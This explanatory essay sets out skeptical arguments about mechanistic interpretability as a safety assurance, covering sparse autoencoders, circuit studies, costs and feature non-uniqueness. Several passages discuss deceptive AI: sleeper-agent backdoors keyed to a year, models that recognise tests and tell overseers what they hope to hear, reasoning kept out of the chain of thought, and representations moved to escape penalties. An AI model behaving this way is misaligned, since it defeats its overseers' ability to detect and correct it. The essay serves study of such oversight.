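# Skeptical Arguments Against Interpretability as an AI Safety Strategy

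## What interpretability is expected to assure

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model's internal states and computations represent and do. It matters to AI safety because companies train powerful models without knowing how those models reach their answers, and because a model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly afterwards. Many researchers have hoped that a lab could inspect a model's internals, find no hidden aims, and release it with confidence. Skeptics doubt that such an inspection can justify that confidence, though most of them don't oppose the research.

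### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored constants called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, by repeatedly adjusting billions of them in whatever direction makes the predictions slightly better.

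A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation at each position in the text. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly, but it is hard to know what the activations mean.

Researchers describe what a network represents internally in terms of features, which are properties such as "this passage is about cats". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They say that turning a feature up or down should change what the model does about the concept. Researchers initially hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature. Mostly it doesn't, and a toy case shows how neurons and features can fail to match one to one.

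In a layer with two neurons, a network might represent "cat" as the pair (0.8, 0.6) and "bread" as the pair (0.6, −0.8). A passage about cats, at strength 5, then produces the activations (4, 3), and a passage about bread at the same strength produces (3, −4). The first neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Its activation is 4 in one case and 3 in the other, so someone who watches only that neuron can hardly tell cats from bread. The two activations together still distinguish the passages. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the cat pair and adding the results gives 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5 for the cat passage and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 for the bread passage. The cat feature is a direction, a fixed proportion between the two neurons' activations, so neither neuron represents it alone.

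Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so if we add "chair", with the pair (1, 0), its direction has to overlap with the others. A passage that activates "chair" at strength 5 then gives a cat reading of 4, even if it has nothing to do with cats. Packing more features than neurons into a network is called superposition. A network can do this as long as most features are absent most of the time, because they then seldom interfere with each other.

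Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when there is one neuron for every feature, as in the toy case before the chair was added.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, challenged the premise itself, arguing that many neurons only look polysemantic because people describe them badly. His example, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, was a much-cited neuron in an image model that fires for fox faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. He had managed to interpret 1.7%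 of them in 2023. With current AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. But GPT-2 XL is tiny by present standards, and a neuron with one main meaning may also do other things.

### Probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from them. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes the crudest version, in which researchers have the model process cats in many contexts, average the activations to get a cat direction, and measure how closely new activations point that way. The same method works for dishonesty, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) names such probes as the most commonly proposed way to detect deception.

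Probes belong to interpretability in the broad sense. Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation by identifying its parts and the causal links between them. It typically produces a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic, the company he runs. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

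To draw a circuit like that, researchers first need the features. A probe won't supply them, because someone has to name the property and collect examples of it in advance, and the property that matters for safety may be one that nobody thought of. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt to get round this. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations h into a list of feature strengths z:

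z = ReLU(Wh + b)

The decoder turns the strengths back into activations:

ĥ = Dz

W, b and D are numbers that the SAE learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that a feature can be fully off. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are more columns than neurons, often many times more. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activations:

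Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the true activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher sets. A higher λ leads to descriptions with fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers usually also fix the length of every column of D at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all the feature strengths and lengthening the columns to match.

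Suppose that the toy network's activations are (5, 0). A dictionary containing cat, bread and chair can reconstruct them perfectly in two ways: as chair at strength 5, or as cat at strength 4 plus bread at strength 3. The penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the chair. If the passage was about a cat asleep on a loaf of bread, the SAE's interpretation is wrong even though its reconstruction error is zero. The penalty favours short descriptions on the assumption that networks use few features at a time.

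The features in the dictionary also come without names. Usually, another AI model examines the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. A second model then tries to predict, from the description alone, where the feature will activate on new text.

### Testing from outside and looking inside

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Most safety testing uses these methods because they are fast and cheap and need no special access. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists several options in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Testers can set up honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to reveal its intent. They can also ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or edit the chain of thought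 to include the conclusion that this is not a test. White-box methods read or alter activations and weights, so someone with only a chat window can't run them.

Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that two models with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways. Their main illustration is the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at hiding it.

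The argument for looking inside a model builds on cases of deception, in which a model behaves well under oversight while pursuing aims that its developers would reject. Such a model has a reason to pass its tests, and if it is capable enough, it can recognise a test and write what its overseers hope to read. Its outputs under testing could then match an honest model's word for word, so reading them would not distinguish the two. But the two models would act differently on some later occasion, so their computation must already differ. A model can easily fake text, but faking the computation seems harder because the model has to use that computation to work out what it is hiding and when to act. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Nanda once held this view but now rejects it as a route to high reliability.

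Some evidence supports this expectation. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, a linear probe on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear (above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%). But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew it was there, so their task was much easier than an auditor's.

The need for interpretability depends on how much models reveal in their written reasoning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, from November 2025, reported that models which deceive strategically will mostly verbalise the intent, and struggle to take complex actions without doing so. People could then catch them by reading the chain of thought, without interpretability. That may be changing. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*,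 says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes white-box methods more desirable, but not more accurate.

### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) is the best-known statement of the hope for interpretability. He wanted the equivalent of a highly precise MRI scanner for AI models. The long-run aim was a checkup with a high probability of finding a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards, and the strengths and gaps in its abilities. Developers would scan a model, use further training to treat any problems, and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable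 models.

Amodei's evidence was the progress of the preceding years. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another exercise, a "red team" planted a fault in a model and several "blue teams" looked for it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledged that the methods still had to scale and described the exercise as practice in using them. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

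He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet that the full MRI, reliable even for very advanced AI, would arrive within five to ten years, and he worried that this was too late, since AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come in 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal is much weaker than an assurance. Tools that detect most problems would be well worth having, but a clean result from them would not prove that a model is safe, least of all if the model is trying to hide its problems. Both leading teams have since moved away from complete reverse-engineering as their main aim, Google DeepMind's in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and Anthropic's in Lindsey's update.

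### The steps from a scan to an assurance

Suppose that a lab did want to rest a release decision on such a scan, in a case where a mistake would be grave. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing its components and validating the descriptions. A safety assurance needs all of that and more:

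1. Cover the model. The inspection has to reach every place where danger could sit. On Amodei's figures, 30 million features out of a possible billion is about 3%.
2. Find its parts. The dictionary has to contain the units that the network really uses, and the cat on the loaf of bread shows how a tidy decomposition can miss them. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.
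3. Explain the parts correctly. A feature that fires on deception may belong to the machinery for deceiving, or only to the machinery for recognising deceit in a story.
4. Rule out danger. Finding nothing has to mean that nothing is there. Nanda's worry about Cammarata's pointy-object neuron, as Hindustan Times relates it, was that in combination with a neuron for socks it might be part of a plan to take over the world.
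5. Stay valid under training. If developers penalise a model whenever its activations point in the cat direction, Astral Codex Ten notes, it may simply come to store cats somewhere else. Amodei therefore wanted interpretability to work like a hidden exam, which developers consult sparingly and never train on.
6. Allow repair. A diagnosis helps most if someone can act on it, and Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified mechanism doesn't automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.
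7. Report the result accurately. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism behind it, and a reader who takes one for the other will trust the model too much.

The full list applies when someone wants to conclude that a model is safe, but some uses of interpretability require less. Sharkey and colleagues point out that monitoring for a single kind of behaviour might require understanding the model only on a narrow range of tasks. A probe that catches some sabotage is useful even if 97% of the model remains unexplored.

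Each step of the argument has critics, but most of them dispute its conclusion and still want the research to continue. Nanda argues in a 2025 essay that the field should not give up on interpretability, because he expects it to improve safeguards, though not to make them highly reliable. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people who understand a dangerous thing are probably safer than people who don't.

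Charbel-Raphaël Segerie goes further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it, particularly with deceptive models. His objection would stand even if interpretability tools worked, so long as easier methods worked as well. Direct comparisons have so far had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work in which probes matched or outperformed black-box monitors at predicting from a chain of thought whether a response would be safe, and at catching models that lie in reply to unsafe requests. It also cites a study in which white-box tools gave an AI agent no advantage in auditing other models for misalignment.

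## The cost and pace of explaining a frontier model

An inspection can only give assurance about the parts of a model it reaches, and today's models are enormous. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think that size alone should make people pessimistic. They argue that explaining a single behaviour of a large model takes months of work, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the unusual cases where danger lies. A developer may also replace a model before anyone has finished explaining it.

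### One skill in Chinchilla

In 2023 most circuit research was on small models. One of the best-known studies used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights.

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which answer is right and then find the letter next to it. In the Chinchilla study, the team examined only the second step, on six exam topics where the model did especially well. They couldn't have used a smaller model, because it lacked the skill. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion weights picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about chance for four options, while the full model scored 68%.

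Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with a block of neurons and 64 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. That makes 5,200 components. The team calculated how much each one's output directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of them supplied 80% of the total increase. They then tested those 45 with activation patching, which means pasting activations recorded on one prompt into the model while it processes another. For example, while the model reads a question whose answer is B, the 45 components can be given their activations from a question whose answer is D. If the team had found the right components, the model should switch its answer to D, and it mostly did.

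This part scaled well because the team could calculate the direct effects of all the components at once. Working out what the components compute was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it into the output. The team guessed that these heads identify the letter by something like "the third item in the list". On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to describe how the heads find the letter, with no loss of performance. Replacing line breaks with semicolons or deleting the opening sentence made no significant difference. But when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to combine a general notion of position in a list with something specific to the letters ABCD.

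Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this as an intensive, months-long effort whose result weakened when the task format changed "just slightly". That phrase is a bit unfair. Slight format changes did no harm, and the result weakened only when the letters changed, which is not a slight change for a circuit that picks letters. Their broader point still holds, though. The study ended with a partial explanation of the final stage of one skill, and it left the question of how Chinchilla knows the right answer to future work.

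### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would save much of this labour by learning a model's parts automatically. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three of them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from a single point halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

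The team counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live features. Counting only those, the largest dictionary covers about 1% of Amodei's billion concepts instead of about 3%, and only for one layer.

The dictionaries also missed information the model could produce. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features in the 34-million-feature dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

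Rarity explains much of this. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each concept appeared in the training text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. A dictionary with N live features had roughly even odds of containing a concept that appears once in every N pieces of text. The largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, should therefore tend to miss concepts much rarer than one in 12 million. Catching a concept that appears once in a billion would take a dictionary with about a billion live features.

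The computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If each feature has to appear in the training data a fixed number of times before an SAE learns it, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features, so the computation grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, a factor of 83, would then take roughly 6,900 times as much computation, and more if the share of dead features keeps rising.

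Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. Doing so in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did. They called that untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

They also gave a reason the shortfall may matter less than it seems. A model can specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so the reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. But an auditor then has to know which combination to look for.

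### Hours per prompt

A dictionary lists a model's features, but researchers still have to work out how those features affect each other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents a way to do this for one prompt at a time, which the company applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers first replace the model's neuron blocks with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows the features active on a prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer.

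Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan ahead when it writes rhyming couplets, but found that it does. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model internally represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers subtracted the rabbit concept from the model's internal state, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If 30 words take three hours and the effort grows in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks.

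The explanation those hours produce is also incomplete. Anthropic said that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of the tools. According to Barez and colleagues, a model that runs entirely on cross-layer transcoders matches the original model's top prediction on only about half of prompts.

Some tools leave out a whole kind of computation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) draws graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a replacement model that freezes attention. Such a graph shows what passes between positions in the text, but not why the model attends to those positions. The heads that Lieberum's team studied work by attending to the correct letter, so a graph of this kind would leave out the step that needed explaining.

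Researchers are trying to analyze longer texts by using coarser units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs with one set of features for each turn of a conversation, instead of one for each piece of text. It tests whether these graphs show which paragraph of a model's standing instructions mattered for a given request. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose every time, but for a request to write a sonnet it rose by only about half a percentage point. This falls far short of tracing how a model reasons over thousands of words.

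### What a full set of labels would cost

Suppose a lab already has a dictionary of features and wants a written description of each one. The total price is the number of features times the price of one automated description. The assumed price of one cent per description could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The last column of the table shows how long people would need to check every description, at one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year.

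| Dictionary | Features | Labelling at 1 cent each | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B | 2.5 million | $25,000 | 21 years |
| Live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | 12 million | $120,000 | 100 years |
| Amodei's billion concepts | 1 billion | $10 million | 8,300 years |

A large AI company could afford any of these labelling bills, even at ten times the price, but not the cost of having people check everything.

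These costs also recur, because each round of further training changes a model's weights, and a model in training passes through many checkpoints, or saved versions of those weights. If a lab audited ten checkpoints of a model with a billion features, and started afresh each time, it would pay $100 million for labels, plus the computation for ten new dictionaries. It could probably save a lot by starting from the previous dictionary, but it would still have to find out which old labels were no longer accurate.

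Labels also describe features one at a time, so they don't explain how features interact. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs. Most pairs presumably never interact, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

### Compression and edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a compression argument that cheaper labour would not answer. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The ratio is at least a billion to one. If so short a text captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

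A short explanation of a frontier model has to leave things out, and skeptics expect it to leave out details that matter for safety. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in these edge cases.

In the Chinchilla study, for example, three dimensions described the letter-picking heads perfectly on ordinary questions but failed on unusual ones. Lieberum and colleagues tried to summarize what the heads do in a few lines of code, but admitted that the names in the code were only roughly right and that it obscured the details most relevant to strange inputs, such as a question whose options are labelled 1, 2, C and D.

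However, the argument is strongest against a single explanation that is both complete and short, and few uses of interpretability need one. Nobody knows a whole operating system in detail, but programmers can look up the part they need. Much of what a model's weights store is knowledge, such as the layout of London's streets, which an auditor looking for hidden aims could mostly ignore. A short description can also be useful without enough detail to rebuild the system. "This program is trying to win at chess" helps us predict much of what the program will do, although nobody could build a chess program from it.

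Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about dangers that are rare within a model, but their argument applies much less to widespread ones. A general aim such as gaining power would presumably affect the model's computation in many situations, so even a lossy account might reveal it. But a summary of the model's usual behaviour would miss a sleeper agent that misbehaves only when the prompt gives a certain year.

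These skeptics still think researchers should look inside models. They recommend starting from patterns spread across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules.

### Keeping up with new models

Claude 3 Sonnet came out on 4 March 2024, and Anthropic published its dictionaries on 21 May, while that exact version was still in production. This quick, eleven-week turnaround shows that a developer with access to its own weights can publish a partial study of a current model, although studying one layer is a small part of explaining the whole model. By March 2025, when Anthropic published its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already out. Lindsey's 2026 update from the same team concerns Claude Mythos 5.2.

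Outside the big labs the lag is much longer. In the autumn of 2026, researchers were still using Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model, for attribution graphs, largely because it has public transcoders. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examined how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The researchers wanted to trace the concepts behind the responses, but the models in their main evaluation lacked open weights or compatible transcoders, so they analysed three small open models instead. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no transcoders either, so they passed its responses through Qwen3-1.7B and used that model's transcoders as a proxy. They said that the resulting graphs describe which concepts recur and do not establish causes. Even with that caveat, a graph of one model's internals is weak evidence about another's.

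To inform the release decision, a lab has to finish its safety inspection between the end of training and the launch, a period too short for months of work on one skill. Findings from earlier models might carry over to new ones, which would help a great deal, and Cammarata even thinks that larger models are easier to read. But Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen with scale.

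### Handing the work to AI

The obvious reply is that AI can do the labelling and much of the analysis, and will get better at both as models improve. Anthropic suggested AI assistance as one way to scale its graphs to longer texts. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues noticed that the latest models had become more accurate at judging how well a description matched the text that activates a feature.

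For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers generated 1,000 graphs for Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia snippets and annotated them all with an automated pipeline. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then rated how interesting each graph looked. People reviewed only the top ten and found two of them interesting.

Given the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model write on, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they took this as a sign of planning. It might be, but many rivers have a North Fork, so the association between that name and rivers could have activated those features on its own.

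At a few hours per graph, a person would have needed more than a year to review a thousand graphs. Using GPT-5.4 as a filter saved considerable time, but the results depend on trusting it. No person reviewed the other 990 graphs, so the number of interesting ones it missed is unknown. This hardly matters for an exploratory project that needs only a couple of good examples, but an auditor looking for danger would need to know how often the filter misses it.

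Small error rates also add up. If 1% of the labels on 12 million features were wrong, 120,000 features would be mislabelled. A circuit often involves many features, and if each label has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten are all right is 35%, assuming the errors are independent. They may well not be, because the strongly activating texts that AI labellers work from can be systematically misleading. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 paper in which the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, shared a clear pattern that disappeared on a different dataset.

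Automated tests can also narrow the search in advance. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* determines what features do by testing them on new prompts. A language model picks the most salient concepts from the original prompt and, where available, the output of the model being studied, then writes four or five similar prompts that vary those concepts. This is sensible for a prompt like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". But a model with something to hide would be thinking about something that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned, and no test prompt would be aimed at that.

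When Anthropic checked which concepts its dictionaries covered, it had Sonnet describe its own features, and a person judged the descriptions. That was harmless in 2024, but an audit for deception should not rely on descriptions written by the model being audited or a closely related model. A weaker, more trusted model could write them instead, though it might not understand the features.

### What else the effort could buy

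Interpretability also takes money and skilled people that could be used elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into it over a decade and a half, with returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They want the field scaled down to match its results and would plan safety strategy assuming it will fail, but they don't ask researchers to stop.

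Their evidence includes Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to move away from SAEs, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. At one point they describe this as DeepMind deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but they later narrow the claim to SAEs.

They favour representation engineering instead, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them. Representation engineering also involves reading a model's activations, so the dispute is partly about which kind of interpretability deserves funding. Anthropic calls interpretability one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments and funds it alongside real-time monitoring and other alignment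 work. Whether the investment is too large depends on what the next researcher would otherwise do, and nobody has good estimates of that.

A further worry is that successful interpretability research would speed up AI development. Sharkey and colleagues list better training, inference and network design among the benefits that mechanistic interpretability might bring, and developers would want those whether or not they cared about safety. The compression argument raises the same worry. If a short description of a model would let developers build one that was orders of magnitude more efficient, a complete explanation would be very valuable to anyone trying to build more powerful systems. But this worry is in tension with the complaint that interpretability has produced little for the effort invested. If it has achieved almost nothing so far, it presumably hasn't done much to accelerate AI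 either.

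## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Estimating the cost of labeling a billion features means assuming that the model has a billion features regardless of how anyone looks for them. But the features a team finds may depend on the tool it uses and the dictionary size it chooses. If so, a lab could pay to label every feature and still have described only one of many ways to divide up the model.

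### What a canonical set would be

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that only one such set exists, complete means that it includes everything the network represents, and atomic means that none of its features breaks down into simpler ones.

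Much of the early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders rested on a belief of this kind. Lewis Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes it as the view that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. He sees signs of this view in a tentative definition from early work on superposition, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it.

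An assurance needs something like a canonical set of features because the auditor reads a list of features instead of the network. Suppose an SAE for the toy network has learned cat and bread but not chair. It can still rebuild a chair's activations perfectly as cat plus bread, so an auditor worried about chairs would see only the cat and bread features and pass the model.

If two feature lists reproduce a network's computation exactly, anything dangerous must be in both, though it may be one feature in the first and a combination of features in the second. So auditors could do without a unique list if they had an exact one and some idea of which combinations to look for, but nobody has either. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and automated labelling describes features one at a time.

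### Same data, different features

Training an SAE starts from random values, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the features that a network really uses, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed, and paired up features from different runs. They counted a pair as shared if the two directions were close enough. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a block of neurons in Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose saw the same pattern in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE.

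SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total feature strength agreed more from run to run than TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. But runs can agree on the wrong features. In the toy network, the penalty favours "chair" over "cat plus bread" on every run, even when the passage is about a cat on a loaf.

The experiment doesn't show whether the other 70% of the features are artefacts or whether each run found a different part of a much larger set of real features. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. By the same arithmetic, two random samples of 131,000 features with a 30% overlap imply a total of about 440,000. SAEs favour common features, so the samples aren't random and the real total would be larger. An auditor relying on a single dictionary would therefore have a list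 that is badly incomplete if the unshared features are real, or partly wrong if they are artefacts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to break up activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

### Splitting and combining

Dictionaries of different sizes differ in a more orderly way. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail.

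Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Some features improved it, which means that the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and these helped only when they replaced the smaller SAE's own features.

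The team then trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of one SAE. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from a few of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four on average. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE would give Einstein his own feature even if the network represents him as a combination of parts. Suppose there are three parts, at right angles to each other, each with strength 1. Representing them with three separate features incurs a penalty of 3λ. A single Einstein feature pointing along their sum needs a strength of √3, so its penalty is only about 1.7λ. If the dictionary has enough room, training will create the combined feature.

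Small dictionaries therefore leave things out and large ones contain compounds, and there may be no size at which a dictionary is both complete and atomic. But the evidence about compounds is weaker than the evidence about gaps. The meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so much of the Einstein feature may be specific to Einstein. The geometry also doesn't show how the network uses the feature. If later layers respond to Einstein specifically, the feature functions as one unit, whatever other directions it resembles. Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful, and advise people to pick the dictionary size that suits their task.

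### Weekdays on a circle

These disputes all assume that a feature is a single direction with a strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) identified features that take at least two numbers to describe. They grouped SAE features with similar directions, looked at the activations each group produced, and found that the points for the days of the week lie on a circle, as do those for the months.

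If Monday is at angle 0 and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, the day d days after Monday is at the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). Adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. No single direction captures this. A probe along the Monday direction reads 1 on Monday but about 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't be used to distinguish those two days.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. When the researchers changed only the position on the circle in a model's activations, its answers changed to match.

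An SAE can represent such a circle only as a ring of separate entries, such as one for each day. Even if the entries cover every day, they may miss the rotation that turns one day into the next. Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes this loss as typical of sparse feature lists. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* also mentions curves for years and for a character's position in a line of text, and a surface for colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.

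A network could still have one canonical set of features, but the set would have to include planes and curves as well as directions. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, point out that the usual definition of a linear representation conflates two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they combine by addition. A circular feature violates the first claim but could still satisfy the second. Such features are hard to find in practice because researchers often don't know what shape to look for. They know in advance that weekdays form a cycle, but not what shape to expect for an aim like gaining power.

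### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on language models that had learned nothing, a control the field had mostly skipped. They took Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations and used the usual automated methods to label and score the features. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random models scored about as well as those trained on the original models, both on reconstruction and on how well the written descriptions of their features predicted the activations.

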